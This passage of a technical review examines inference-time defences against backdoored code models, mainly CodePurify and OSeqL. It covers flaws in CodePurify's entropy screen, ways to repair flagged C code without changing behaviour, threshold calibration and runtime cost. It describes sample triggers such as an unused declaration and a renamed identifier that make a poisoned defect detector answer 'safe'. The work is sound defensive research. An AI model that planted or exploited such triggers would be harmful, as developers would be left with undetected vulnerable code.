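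The idea is reasonable, but the formulas as printed do not put it into practice.

### A worked example

Suppose a snippet has six elements, one of which is a trigger with a score of 0.68, as in `qsv_dec`. Mu and colleagues describe the other changes only as tiny, so assume that the remaining five elements each score 0.01.

The exponentials are *e*^0.68 = 1.974 for the trigger and *e*^0.01 = 1.010 for each other element, and they add up to 7.024. The trigger's share is therefore 1.974 / 7.024 = 0.281, and each other element's share is 0.144. The trigger's score is 68 times as large as each of the others, but its share is only about twice as large.

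The entropy is −0.281 × log 0.281 − 5 × 0.144 × log 0.144, or about 1.75 nats. The maximum, reached when all six scores are identical, is log 6, or about 1.79 nats. The snippet's entropy is only about 2% below that maximum, even though this is as clear a case as a defender could hope for.

The softmax causes this. Neural networks usually apply it to scores that can differ by many units, and a difference of 10 makes one share about 22,000 times as large as another. Suspicion scores differ by at most 1, so the largest share is at most *e* times the smallest. This limits how uneven the shares can be, so the entropy is always within about 0.12 nats of its maximum, regardless of the number of elements.

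### Why the number of elements outweighs the trigger

The maximum entropy rises with the number of elements, from 1.79 nats for six elements to 3.00 for 20 and 4.09 for 60. Most of the difference in entropy between two snippets therefore comes from their size.

Adding one harmless element to the example, so that one score is 0.68 and six are 0.01, raises the entropy to 1.91 nats, which is higher than any clean snippet with six elements can reach. At any length, when one element stands out and the rest have equal scores, even the strongest possible trigger, with a score of 1 against 0 for everything else, lowers the entropy less than adding one element raises it.

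In long functions, the trigger barely lowers the entropy. With one score of 0.68 and 59 scores of 0.01, the entropy is 4.089 nats, against a maximum of 4.094. To flag this snippet, a defender would have to set *t* above 4.089, which would also flag every snippet with 59 elements or fewer, clean or not. A single entropy threshold therefore works mostly as a filter for short code. Devign functions average 55 lines, so many probably have at least 60 elements.

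### What the threshold of 0.1 could mean

A snippet with at least two elements has the lowest possible entropy when it has exactly two, with scores of 1 and 0. Their shares are then 0.731 and 0.269, and the entropy is 0.58 nats. Every function with a name and a statement has at least two elements, so with *t* = 0.1 the printed rule would never flag a function, and CodePurify would return the victim model's original answer every time.

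The minimum entropy is 0.84 with base 2 and 0.25 with base 10, so changing the base of the logarithm does not bring it down to 0.1. Dividing the entropy by its maximum does not either, because the result always lies between 0.84 and 1.

The reported effect of *t* also contradicts the stated rule. Under that rule, raising *t* makes CodePurify flag more snippets and alter more clean code, so clean accuracy should fall or at best stay level. At *t* = 0 the screen should flag nothing, because entropy is never negative, and clean accuracy should equal that of the undefended model. But when Mu and colleagues varied *t* on defect detection, clean accuracy rose sharply between 0 and 0.1 and then grew much more slowly. That pattern suggests a rule that flags a snippet when some quantity is above *t*, so that *t* = 0 flags almost everything and higher values flag less.

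*t* may also be a proportion, since Mu and colleagues say they select it according to the percentage of clean samples they do not want to purify. This would explain why accuracy rises with *t*, but *t* = 0.1 would then leave only a tenth of clean snippets unpurified. In their program repair tests, the full method barely lowered CodeBERT's BLEU score, whereas purifying every snippet gave a score 25% lower than the full method's. The full method must therefore leave most clean snippets unchanged.

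The same comparison is good evidence that the code behind the published results does distinguish triggered snippets from clean ones, because a filter that only detected short code could not block most triggers while leaving most clean snippets of similar length unchanged. Most likely, the program computes something different from the formulas in the paper, and the idea of measuring concentration works better than the paper's definition of it.

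The definition of *t* remains unclear, and there seems to be no public code that would settle it. As of September 2025, the paper by Mu and colleagues had only one version, submitted in October 2024. Chen and colleagues, who ran CodePurify as a baseline in their 2026 study, cite that version. They report using the original configuration but do not give a value for *t*, and they refer readers to their own repository for the settings. Their implementation evidently flagged some snippets, because CodePurify lowered the success rate of natural triggers, which arise from ordinary training, from 37.7% to 15.4% in defect detection with CodeBERT. The printed rule with *t* = 0.1 would have left that rate unchanged. Their repository is therefore the best place for a reimplementer to look first, though it would show how Chen and colleagues interpreted the method, not necessarily what Mu and colleagues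 ran.

### A normalisation to test

A reimplementer can keep the two observations and replace the softmax. The simplest option is to divide each score by the total:

*pᵢ = Iᵢ / Σⱼ Iⱼ*

The next step is to compute the entropy of these shares, divide it by log *N* to correct for length, and subtract the result from 1:

*C(X) = 1 − H(p) / log N*

*C* measures concentration. It is 0 when all elements have the same score and 1 when a single element accounts for the whole change. The screen flags a snippet when *C* is above the threshold.

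Another option is to keep the softmax but first multiply every score by a constant, such as 10, so that differences between scores have more effect. The same correction for length then applies. The table compares both options with the printed formula. In each triggered snippet, one element scores 0.68 and all others score 0.01. The clean snippet with six elements has invented scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, and the clean snippet with 60 elements has each of these scores ten times.

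| Snippet | Entropy as printed (nats) | Concentration, scores divided by their total | Concentration, softmax of scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 elements, triggered | 1.751 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 6 elements, clean | 1.789 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 60 elements, triggered | 4.089 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| 60 elements, clean | 4.092 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Both options separate triggered from clean snippets at either length, but the printed entropy does not. Dividing by the total also makes 0.1 a workable cut-off in all four cases, and clean accuracy would rise with *t*, as Mu and colleagues report. This match is weak evidence about what the original program does, because the clean scores are made up.

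Dividing the scores by their total ignores how large the changes are. If a model is so certain that masking one element changes its confidence by 0.001 and masking each of five others changes it by 0.00001, the concentration is 0.85, higher than for the real trigger in the table. The screen would flag the snippet over a change too small to matter. Requiring the largest score to exceed a minimum prevents this, as it would for OSeqL. If all the scores are zero, the division is impossible, and the screen should treat the snippet as clean.

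The scaled softmax keeps small changes small, but the defender has to choose the multiplier. A large multiplier exaggerates ordinary differences in clean code, while a small one brings back the original problem.

Overlapping elements reduce the concentration under both options. If a trigger statement and the variable name inside it both score 0.68 and five other elements each score 0.01, dividing by the total gives a concentration of 0.55, compared with 0.80 if the statement and the name counted as one element. When an identifier appears nowhere else, counting it and the statement around it as one element would avoid this reduction. This applies to many dead-code triggers that declare an unused variable.

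Before relying on any version, a reimplementer should check whether the flagged clean snippets are much shorter or longer than the rest. If they are, the measure still depends on length. Another useful check is to poison a small model with a known trigger and plot clean accuracy against *t*. If the definition matches the paper's, the curve should climb steeply until *t* reaches about 0.1 and then flatten.

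## Repairing the flagged code without changing what it does

After a screen flags a suspect element, it must still produce a version of the snippet that is safe to give the victim model. Since a trigger doesn't change what the program does, a correct repair shouldn't either. The defender never sees the clean original but can compare the repaired snippet's behavior with that of the submitted one. If the two behave differently, the screen has either flagged the wrong element or repaired it badly.

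### Four kinds of repair

The simplest repair is deletion, which Hussain and colleagues leave to a human reviewer.

Renaming replaces every occurrence of a suspect variable or function name with a harmless one. It needs no language model, because the compiler will accept any unused name.

CodePurify uses CodeBERT, a masked language model trained to predict hidden tokens from the tokens around them, to fill in the placeholders in the masked copy. CodeBERT gets no extra training for this task. The victim model then runs on the filled-in code. Mu and colleagues suggest that InCoder or ChatGPT could also fill in the placeholders. They prefer filling to deletion because deleting code can lose part of its meaning, and deleting a name leaves code that no longer parses.

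Normalisation rewrites every incoming snippet into a standard form, for example by renaming all local variables to `v0`, `v1` and so on and removing dead code. Because it applies to every snippet, it needs no detection step or threshold, and it would remove most simple triggers along with anything else unusual about the code.

### One function, three cases

This C function returns one of a device's registers:

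```c
int read_reg(const struct dev *d, unsigned idx) {
    if (idx > d->count)
        return -1;
    return d->regs[idx];
}
```

The array `regs` holds `count` entries, numbered from 0, so the check should use `>=`. With `>`, a caller who passes `count` reads one entry past the end of the array. A good defect detector should label the function vulnerable.

Suppose an attacker adds the unused declaration `int capacity = 5333;` as the first line of a function's body, the backdoored model answers "safe", and the screen flags the new line. Deleting the line restores the function exactly. CodePurify cannot delete it, because it keeps the keyword `int` and has CodeBERT replace the remaining tokens. If CodeBERT writes `int i = 0;`, the program behaves the same. If it writes `int idx = 0;`, the declaration clashes with the parameter `idx` and the code no longer compiles. Even a valid replacement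 leaves another unused declaration, which might still activate a backdoor trained on a family of such lines. Mu and colleagues' argument against deletion is sound for names and working statements, but deletion is the better repair for dead code.

This time the attacker renames the identifier `idx` to `qty` in all three places. Deleting one line doesn't remove the trigger, because the name remains on the others. Renaming `qty` to any unused name removes the trigger and preserves the code's behaviour.

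CodePurify masks all three occurrences, but Mu and colleagues do not explain how it ensures that CodeBERT fills them with the same name. CodeBERT might write `idx` in the signature and `i` in the last line, which would not compile. If `qty` takes up a single token, CodeBERT could also fill the last gap with the number 0. The line `return d->regs[0];` compiles and removes the out-of-bounds read, but the function then returns the first register whatever index the caller passes. A "safe" classification would then be correct for the repaired code but wrong for the code the developer is about to merge.

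A reimplementer can avoid this by using one name for all the gaps. One way to choose it is to sum the log-probabilities CodeBERT gives each candidate name across the gaps, skip any name already in use, and fill every gap with the highest-scoring candidate left.

**A false alarm on a bounds check.** Now take the correct version of the function, with `>=` and no trigger. The model answers "safe", largely because of the check, so masking the check causes a large change in confidence and the screen flags it. Every available repair does damage:

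| Repair | Behaviour of the repaired function |
|---|---|
| Delete the line `if (idx >= d->count)` | Returns −1 for every index, because `return -1;` now always runs |
| Delete the line `return -1;` | Reads the array only when the index is out of range, because the last line is now the body of the `if` |
| Delete the whole `if` statement | Reads the array at any index the caller passes |
| Mask the `if` statement and fill it in as `if (idx > d->count) return -1;` | Reads one entry past the end when the index equals `count` |

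All four versions compile, though a compiler with warnings enabled would probably report a problem in the second. Three contain an out-of-bounds read, the kind of defect the model is supposed to find. If the model then classifies one of these as "vulnerable", it is detecting a defect that the screen created.

### When a repair preserves meaning

Deleting a statement is safe only if the statement is provably dead. A declaration like `capacity` is dead if nothing reads the variable afterwards, including macros and inline assembly, and computing its initial value has no other effect. For example, `int capacity = init_device();` may switch on a device even if the code never uses the result. A guarded block is dead if its condition can never hold, which a compiler cannot always prove. The screen should delete whole statements instead of lines of text, and leave an empty statement (a lone semicolon)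 in place of each one. Otherwise the next statement can become the body of an `if`, as in the second row of the table.

Renaming is safe under these conditions:

- The screen changes every reference to the variable and nothing else. In C, a struct field can have the same name as a local variable, and the field must keep its name.
- The new name does not clash with another variable, a macro or a reserved word.
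- The old name is not external, meaning that no code outside the snippet defines it or relies on it.

In `read_reg`, the names `d` and `idx` are local. The names `count` and `regs` come from the definition of `struct dev`, and other files may call `read_reg` by name.

The last condition matters less when the repaired code goes only to a classifier. Renaming `read_reg` would do little harm there, because the classifier's input doesn't include the callers. But renaming a function that the snippet calls can make the label wrong. If the screen flags `strcpy` in a clean but vulnerable function and CodeBERT replaces it with another call, the reason for the "vulnerable" label disappears. Mu and colleagues mask every distinct identifier and describe no exception for external names.

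The screen can check in advance whether deleting dead code or renaming a local name is safe, but it has no such check for filling a masked statement. If the hidden statement was live, the replacement has to do the same job, and CodeBERT can only guess that job from the surrounding code. In `read_reg`, the code around the gap doesn't show whether the original check used `>` or `>=`. A cautious screen would therefore delete only code it can prove is dead, rename only local names, and refer everything else to a person.

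### Normalising every input

Normalisation has to meet the same conditions for every name and statement in every snippet, so its tools need to be very reliable, and the published ones are not. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) took 39 code transformations that four earlier publications had presented as preserving meaning, applied them to Devign functions, and checked up to 20 results of each by hand. They found that 23 of the 39 changed what the code does. One variable-renaming tool did not account for inline assembly. Another transformation moved the declaration of `i` into a `for` loop, although a later loop still used it.

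Hort and colleagues ran two defect detectors, VulBERTa and PLBART, on functions before and after applying the 16 remaining transformations, and the detectors' answers changed in 49% of cases. The four transformations that applied to every function only altered whitespace, comments or dead code. When VulBERTa took a majority vote over the original function and its transformed versions, its accuracy fell from 64.7% to about 51%. Always answering "safe" would have been more accurate, since about 54% of Devign functions are safe.

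A rate so close to a coin toss is surprising, and the exact figure should be replicated before anyone relies on it. Still, it suggests a serious risk in giving normalised code to a model trained only on ordinary code. Training the model on normalised code would probably help, but most users of someone else's model cannot retrain it. Hort and colleagues did not test backdoored models, so their results do not show how many attacks normalisation would stop.

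If a harmless edit can change a detector's output this easily, a changed output after one of the other repairs is weak evidence that the screen removed a trigger.

### Who receives the repaired code

Defect detection and clone detection need the repaired code only as input to the classifier. The screen can then discard the repaired copy while the developer keeps working with the original, so a bad repair can cause a wrong label but cannot put bad code into the project.

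Wrongly labeling vulnerable code "safe" does much more harm than wrongly labeling safe code "vulnerable". If the repair of `read_reg` removes the bounds check and the model answers "vulnerable", a reviewer wastes a few minutes on a safe function. If the repair removes a vulnerable call and the answer changes from "vulnerable" to "safe", a real defect may go undetected. Skipping the screen whenever the model answers "vulnerable" prevents the second error, as long as the attacker wants vulnerable code to look safe. The same rule works for clone detection if the attacker wants the answer "not a clone".

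In program repair, the victim model reads the snippet after the screen has repaired it and writes a corrected function, which the developer may then merge. If the screen has removed the bounds check from `read_reg`, the corrected function will probably lack it too. The developer sees a patch that drops a safety check and can't tell that the screen removed it before the model saw the code. Renaming causes a smaller problem. If the screen has renamed `idx` to `v0`, the output will use `v0`, and the screen has to change it back before showing the result. It can do this only if it kept a record of the change and used a name that occurs nowhere else.

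One way to limit the damage is a three-way merge, which version control systems use to combine two people's edits to the same file. Here the starting point is the repaired snippet, and the merge combines the edits that turn it back into the submitted snippet with the edits the model made. This keeps the model's edits and restores whatever the screen changed, including the bounds check. If both sets of edits touch the same lines, the merge reports a conflict for a person to resolve. Restoring everything would also restore a real trigger, so the screen should leave out any element it has proved to be dead code. Neither Hussain and colleagues nor Mu and colleagues tried this.

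### Checking a repair, cheapest first

A screen can check a repair against the submitted snippet before using it. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most computation.

| Check | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | Unbalanced braces, fills that are not valid C | Well-formed code that does the wrong thing |
| Compile | Undeclared names, clashing names, wrong types | All four bad repairs of the bounds check |
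| Data-flow analysis | Flagged statements that affect the rest of the code | Dead code behind a condition that the analysis cannot resolve |
| Existing tests | Changed behaviour on the inputs tested | The off-by-one read, unless a test passes an index equal to `count` |
| Equivalence checking on generated inputs | Most remaining differences | Rare inputs, and effects that the comparison does not record |

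Parsing takes almost no time, and CodePurify already runs a parser. It would also catch OSeqL's false alarms on lone curly braces.

Compiling a function requires the rest of its project. The QEMU function from the OSeqL examples uses the type `RDMAContext` and calls `g_malloc0`, but defines neither. A tool that checks pull requests has the whole project, but a tool that receives one pasted function can often only parse it.

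Data-flow analysis traces where each value comes from and where the program uses it. Unlike the other checks, it is most useful before the repair, because it can show that a flagged statement is live. In `read_reg`, the `if` statement decides whether the array access runs, so a screen with this check would not delete the `if`. The analysis will also block some correct deletions when it cannot resolve the condition that guards the dead code, and a person has to review those cases.

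Tests check code only on the inputs that someone thought of. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) measured how often they miss changes in behavior. Six language models each rewrote 364 Python programs twice, once for speed and once for simplicity, with instructions to leave a program unchanged if they could not rewrite it safely. After removing rewrites that failed to compile or ran out of time, Dristi and Dwyer ran each remaining rewrite and its original on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Of 3,538 rewrites, 933 (26%) behaved differently from the original, and 202 of those 933 (about 22%) still passed the programs' own tests.

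The test suites missed about the same share in a benchmark with 21 tests per problem as in one with three. These models rewrote whole programs, whereas CodePurify fills one gap, so the 26% does not estimate how often CodePurify damages code. It is still a reason for caution about Mu and colleagues' suggestion to use a chat model for the fill, though models newer than the six tested probably make fewer such mistakes.

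The method in that study, differential fuzzing, runs two programs on the same generated inputs and compares the results. Generating valid inputs used to take a lot of manual work. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) automates this by having a language model write a generator that turns random bytes into valid inputs. The tool tests the generator and then searches for inputs that reach new parts of either program. By default it stops after 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds. If the results differ on any input, the programs are not equivalent.

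Dristi and Dwyer tested DIFUZZI on 500 pairs of programs. It detected every non-equivalent pair in which the second program was a copy of the first with one small edit, the kind of difference a bad fill would usually make. It also detected 92% of the non-equivalent pairs whose programs were written independently. Three language models used as judges detected 95 to 100% of the pairs with small edits, but only 51 to 82% of the independently written ones. These rates cover only non-equivalent pairs, and any similarity score below 1 counted as a detection, so a judge that scored every pair below 1 would have reached 100%.

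In its current form, DIFUZZI would not help with `read_reg`. It supports only Python and Java, needs programs that run on their own, and compares only return values and printed output. The purpose of much C code is to change memory or control a device, and comparing return values would miss a repair that broke this. A defender could build a similar test for C by hand, but the generator would have to create a valid `struct dev` and choose indices near `count`, because random 32-bit indices would almost never hit the one value where `>` and `>=` differ.

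Agreement on a thousand inputs does not prove that two programs are equivalent. Dristi and Dwyer write that formal methods, which can prove it, do not scale. But a defender who wants to delete a statement only needs to prove that nothing depends on it. This is much narrower than proving two arbitrary programs equivalent, and it is easy when the statement assigns a constant to an unused variable.

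### What accuracy and BLEU show about meaning

Neither Hussain and colleagues, who built OSeqL, nor Mu and colleagues, who built CodePurify, compiled or ran any repaired code. This matters less for OSeqL, which only identifies a suspect line. CodePurify uses its repairs, and Mu and colleagues acknowledge that a repair may change what the code means. They infer that this rarely matters because clean accuracy and BLEU barely fall when CodePurify is applied.

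The inference has some value, since a screen that often broke clean code would lower both numbers. But most clean snippets pass through CodePurify unaltered, and they dominate the average. If a screen altered 2% of clean functions and every repair turned a right answer into a wrong one, accuracy would fall by only two points. Mu and colleagues do not report what share of clean snippets CodePurify altered, so we can't tell from the small losses how often a repair goes wrong.

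An unchanged label is also weak evidence that the code's meaning is unchanged. The Devign models are often wrong even on clean code, and they may well predict the same label for `>` and `>=`.

BLEU has two further problems. It measures how many short token sequences in the model's output also appear in a reference answer, here the developer's real fix, so it never compares the repaired input with the submitted one. Also, a fix usually repeats most of the buggy function, so a patch that has lost one bounds check can still overlap heavily with the reference.

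Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, give the example of a Python function that tests whether a string is a palindrome. Changing a single `!=` to `==` leaves the text and structure almost the same, with a similarity of 0.99, but the changed function's output matched the original's on none of the generated inputs. A rewrite that compares the string with its reverse has a similarity of only 0.48, and its output matched on all of them. They also tested CodeBLEU, which combines BLEU with comparisons of syntax and data flow. Its scores averaged 0.97 for pairs that looked alike but behaved differently, and 0.49 for pairs that behaved the same. They did not test plain BLEU, but they cite several studies that found it a weak indicator of whether code works.

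A large fall in BLEU is more informative than a stable score. The 25% loss for CodeBERT when CodePurify repairs every input, and the 32% loss for CodeT5, suggest that its repairs often damage clean code. A version that repaired only identifiers kept higher clean scores than one that repaired only statements, and Mu and colleagues explain this by the loss of meaning when CodePurify replaces a statement. (Anyone who wants to use one of these partial versions should go by how the paper defines them, because its closing advice swaps the two.)

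The published numbers are even less informative for triggered inputs in program repair. Mu and colleagues report BLEU only for clean samples. For triggered samples, they count how often the model writes the attacker's infinite loop, so a fill that turned the function into nonsense would count as a successful defence as long as the model didn't write the loop.

They inserted the triggers themselves, so they have the clean version of every triggered function and could have used a program to compare each repaired snippet with it. If the repair is correct, the two should differ only by a harmless statement for a dead-code trigger, or by one consistent change of name for a renamed identifier. This comparison needs no compiler or tests, and it would show in how many of the blocked attacks the repair left the developer's code intact.

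## Setting the alarm threshold and the time budget

Every false alarm sends clean code to a reviewer or to a repair step that may damage it. Nearly all incoming code is clean, so even a modest false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

### How many alarms are false

Suppose one input in 1,000 contains a trigger, though the true rate depends on who is attacking. In the configuration with its highest F1 score (CodeBERT on defect detection, ignoring lone braces), OSeqL flagged 27% of clean functions. At that rate, a reviewer would see about 272 false alarms for every real trigger. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the reviewer would see about 10.

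More generally, if a share *π* of inputs is triggered, the screen catches a share *d* of those, and it flags a share *f* of clean inputs, then the number of false alarms per trigger caught is

*f(1 − π) / (dπ)*

The table assumes that the screen catches every trigger.

| False alarm rate | 1 input in 100 triggered | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 27 | 272 | about 27,000 |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
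| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |

The configuration above had an F1 score of 0.88 on a test set in which half the inputs were triggered. If only one input in 1,000 were triggered and the error rates stayed the same, the score would be about 0.007.

The reviewer's workload depends mostly on the false-alarm rate and hardly at all on how rare triggers are. If a team receives 500 functions a day and each alarm takes two minutes to review, a 27% false-alarm rate means about 136 alarms and four and a half hours of work, while a 1% rate means 5 alarms and ten minutes. A reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred harmless lines will probably also look less carefully at the next one.

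The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of functions a pull request changes. If a pull request changes ten functions and false alarms occur independently, a 1% false alarm rate per function flags at least one function in about 10% of clean pull requests, and a 27% rate flags at least one in 96%.

### Choosing the threshold from clean code

The defender can start from the number of alarms the team can handle and work back to a threshold:

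1. Collect clean samples that resemble the incoming code and that the victim model did not see in training.
2. Run the screen on each sample and record the score it uses to decide.
3. Sort the scores and place the threshold so that the share of samples on the suspicious side equals the alarm budget.
4. Read the flagged samples by hand.
5. Estimate how far the true false alarm rate could be from the budget.

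Mu and colleagues do much the same for CodePurify but don't state their budget. Their validation set for defect detection has 2,732 functions, so a 1% budget would flag 27 of them. At the speed they report, scoring the set would take about ten minutes.

It remains unclear what *t* measures, but the procedure works for any score if the reimplementer knows whether low or high values are suspicious. Low values are suspicious for entropy as the paper defines it, while high values are suspicious for the concentration measure *C*.

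OSeqL reports either a line or nothing, so it has no score to compare with a threshold. One possible score is the largest change in the model's predicted probability among the lines whose deletion flips the answer, or zero if no line does. The threshold is then the smallest change that raises an alarm. This should remove false alarms on C functions that the model scores near 0.5, but it may not help much with clone detection. If the model is almost certain about a clean pair, any flip requires a change of nearly 0.5 or more, so a threshold high enough to stop these false alarms might also miss real triggers. Nobody appears to have tested this.

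Reading the flagged samples guards against a contaminated calibration set. Triggered samples should get the highest suspicion scores, so if 1% of the supposedly clean samples contain the trigger and the budget is also 1%, they will use up the whole budget and the threshold will fall among their scores. The screen would then miss many triggered inputs. Reading 27 functions at two minutes each takes less than an hour.

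A screen that runs only when the model answers "safe" needs calibration samples that the model also labels "safe", since the screen will never run on any others.

The estimate in step 5 comes from the standard error of a proportion:

*√(p(1 − p)/n)*

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 2,732, the standard error is 0.19 percentage points, so a screen set to flag 1% of clean inputs may flag between 0.6% and 1.4% of them (95% range). With only 200 clean samples, the range is ±1.4 points and the threshold depends on two functions. A false-alarm budget of 0.1% is hard to set even with 2,732 samples, because only about three of them lie beyond the threshold.

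These figures assume that the defender picked the score before calibration. A defender who tries several versions and keeps the one that does best on the calibration set needs separate clean samples to measure the final false alarm rate.

### Putting a ceiling on the false alarm rate

If the threshold is set at the 1% quantile, the actual false-alarm rate is about as likely to be above 1% as below it. *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows how to choose a threshold that keeps the rate under a ceiling with a stated probability. The method relies on conformal prediction, which uses the ranks of past scores to make guarantees without assuming any particular distribution.

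The defender chooses a ceiling *α* and an acceptable probability *δ* that the true rate exceeds it. Higher scores are more suspicious, and *F̂(λ)* is the share of the *n* clean samples that score at or below *λ*. The threshold *λ* must satisfy

*F̂(λ) = 1 − α + √(log(2/δ) / (2n))*

Without the square root, this is the quantile from the previous procedure. The square root adds a safety margin by moving the threshold further out.

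With *δ* = 0.05 and 2,732 samples, the margin is 2.6 points, so to keep the false alarm rate under 5%, the defender sets the threshold so that only 2.4% of the clean samples are beyond it. The defender cannot guarantee a 1% ceiling with this many samples because the margin is larger than the ceiling, and the formula would need about 18,500 samples to give any threshold at all. In such cases, Xian and colleagues set the threshold at the highest clean score.

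The margin is this wide because it holds for every possible threshold. A defender who fixes the budget in advance can use the binomial distribution to get a narrower one. If the threshold flags only 18 of the 2,732 clean samples, instead of 27, the defender can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, because a threshold with a true rate of 1% or more would flag so few at most about 4% of the time. Even 299 clean samples are enough for this guarantee if the threshold is the highest score among them, though a threshold that strict may miss more triggers.

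Neither calculation measures how many triggers the screen catches. Xian and colleagues point out that no detection rate can be guaranteed without assumptions about the triggered inputs, which the defender has never seen. *OSCS*, a method for filtering malicious inputs to language models, is meant to control the opposite error, the false acceptance rate. It takes scores from existing detectors and needs no known malicious samples for calibration.

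Xian and colleagues tested their framework against 14 backdoor attacks on image datasets (CIFAR10, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet) and film-review datasets (SST2 and IMDB), but not on code. The score they recommend uses the model's internal representation of each input, which users can't see when they access the model through someone else's interface. But the ceiling applies to any continuous score, so a reimplementer could use it with CodePurify's scores.

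### When the incoming code changes

The ceiling on false alarms holds only if new clean inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration samples. Devign contains functions from open-source C projects, and a company's own code may use different names, longer functions or another language. A threshold tuned on Devign might flag 5% of that company's clean functions instead of 1%. The defender should recalibrate when the project, language or code formatter changes, and when the victim model is replaced, because the scores depend on that model.

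Counting alarms is an easy way to notice unannounced changes. At a true false-alarm rate of 1%, a batch of 2,000 clean inputs should produce about 20 alarms, and nearly always between 11 and 29. If there are 40, either the incoming code has changed or someone is submitting triggers, and a person should read some of the alarms before anyone moves the threshold. A sudden drop may mean that the screen has become less sensitive.

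*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a monitor for large language models, recommends rolling calibration, which keeps updating the clean baseline, when the inputs shift. This saves work, but triggered inputs that the screen misses enter the new baseline, so an attacker who submits enough of them could slowly raise the threshold. Periodically rescoring a fixed set of checked clean samples would show whether this is happening.

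### How many false alarms each response can tolerate

Rejecting inputs requires the lowest false-positive rate. To block no more than 1% of clean ten-function pull requests, the false-positive rate per function has to be about 0.1%. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence takes at least 2,995 clean samples, even if the threshold is set at the highest score among them.

When people review the alarms, the acceptable alarm rate depends on how much time they have. For the team with 500 functions a day, a 1% rate is comfortable, and a 5% rate means 25 alarms, or about 50 minutes of work. At 27%, the team would probably turn the screening off.

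Silent repair lowers accuracy on clean inputs by the false alarm rate multiplied by the share of those repairs that turn a right answer into a wrong one. If a classifier's screen flags 5% of clean inputs and a quarter of the repairs do this, accuracy falls by 1.25 points. Repair can therefore tolerate a higher false alarm rate than rejection, as long as the screen discards the repaired copy afterwards. The alarm threshold should be much stricter when the model writes a patch based on the repaired code.

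The published results allow a rough estimate of CodePurify's false alarm rate on program repair. Purifying every input lowered CodeBERT's BLEU by 25%, or about 21 points, while the full method lowered it by only 0.15 points compared with the undefended model. If flagged functions lose about as much as the average function, the full method changed about 0.7% of clean inputs. The same calculation for CodeT5 gives about 0.5%. These estimates may be off, since flagged functions may be shorter or more fragile than the rest. Still, CodePurify appears able to block most attacks on this task with a false alarm rate under 1%. Mu and colleagues do not report enough detail to repeat the estimate for defect or clone detection.

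### Counting the model calls

A screen also has to fit the time available, which depends mostly on how often it runs the victim model.

OSeqL calls the model once for the original snippet and once for each non-empty line, which comes to 56 calls for the average Devign function and 69 for the average clone pair.

CodePurify makes one call for the original, one for each distinct identifier and one for each statement, or *m + n + 1* in total. If it raises an alarm, it also runs CodeBERT to fill the gap and then the victim model on the repaired code. For the small `area` function with the `capacity` line, CodePurify makes seven calls, or nine with an alarm, compared with five for OSeqL. At a 1% alarm rate, the two extra calls add an average of only 0.02 calls per input.

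The original call is not really overhead, since the user wants that answer anyway. Skipping inputs that the model classifies as "vulnerable" saves all the remaining calls for those inputs.

ONION makes the most calls of the three because it calls GPT-2 once for each word, and a function has many more words than lines.

### Measured times

Mu and colleagues timed the defences on all three tasks. The table shows the average seconds per input and includes the times Hussain and colleagues measured for their own method.

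| Defence | Defect detection | Clone detection | Program repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| CodePurify | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| OSeqL, timed by Mu and colleagues | 0.45 | 1.07 | – |
| OSeqL, timed by Hussain and colleagues | 3.5 | 6 | – |
| ONION | 2.47 | 1.86 | 1.98 |

CodePurify adds about a fifth of a second per function to defect detection, making it about 21 times slower. The undefended time is so close to zero that rounding alone could put the true ratio anywhere from 14 to 43. The delay would be acceptable in an automatic check on pull requests. Screening the 500 functions from the earlier example would take under two minutes with CodePurify and about half an hour with OSeqL at the speed given by Hussain and colleagues.

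The two sets of OSeqL times differ by a factor of about 8 on defect detection and 6 on clone detection. Neither paper reports the hardware or batch size, so the cause is unclear. The gap could come from a slower processor, or from the different outlier rules if Hussain and colleagues' figure includes building an isolation forest for each snippet, which takes longer than computing two quartiles.

The times from Mu and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with each other. Their OSeqL times roughly match running the model calls one after another, since 56 calls at 0.01 seconds would take 0.56 seconds and 69 calls at 0.02 would take 1.38. At 0.01 seconds per call, CodePurify's 0.21 seconds on defect detection would allow only about 21 calls. A 55-line C function usually has more than 20 distinct identifiers and statements, so CodePurify should be slower than OSeqL, not twice as fast. Perhaps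 Mu and colleagues ran CodePurify's masked copies in batches but OSeqL's lines one at a time. If so, the comparison reflects differences in implementation as much as in method. They say that batching can reduce the overhead but not whether they used it.

ONION's times are odd too, because it took longer on defect detection than on clone detection even though the clone pairs have more lines on average. Anyone choosing between these methods should time them on their own machine with the same batch size.

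Mu and colleagues also timed two defences that clean the training data and then retrain the model. These took 1 hour for defect detection, 3 hours for clone detection and 24 hours for program repair, and added no time per input. CodePurify's overhead would add up to the same time after about 18,000 inputs for defect detection, 51,000 for clone detection and 180,000 for program repair. Someone who has the training data and expects more inputs than this could therefore save time by cleaning the data and retraining, provided that the cleaning works.

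### What batching saves

The altered copies don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can run many of them at once. For a small classifier and short functions, all the copies may fit into one or two batches, so the user waits little longer than for a single call. OSeqL can batch its copies as easily as CodePurify can.

Batching shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation. If the server is busy, 50 copies of one function take up capacity that could have served other users. A company that pays per token is charged for all 50.

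### Why generation has a lower relative cost

CodePurify made program repair only 2.4 times slower, compared with 21 times for defect detection, although the delay was longer for repair, at 0.48 seconds against 0.20. The ratio is lower for repair because the undefended model is already slow, taking a separate step to write each token of its answer. Scoring each masked copy adds only one pass, because the model doesn't write a new answer. Mu and colleagues also used the smaller version of the repair dataset, which contains short functions that produce fewer masked copies.

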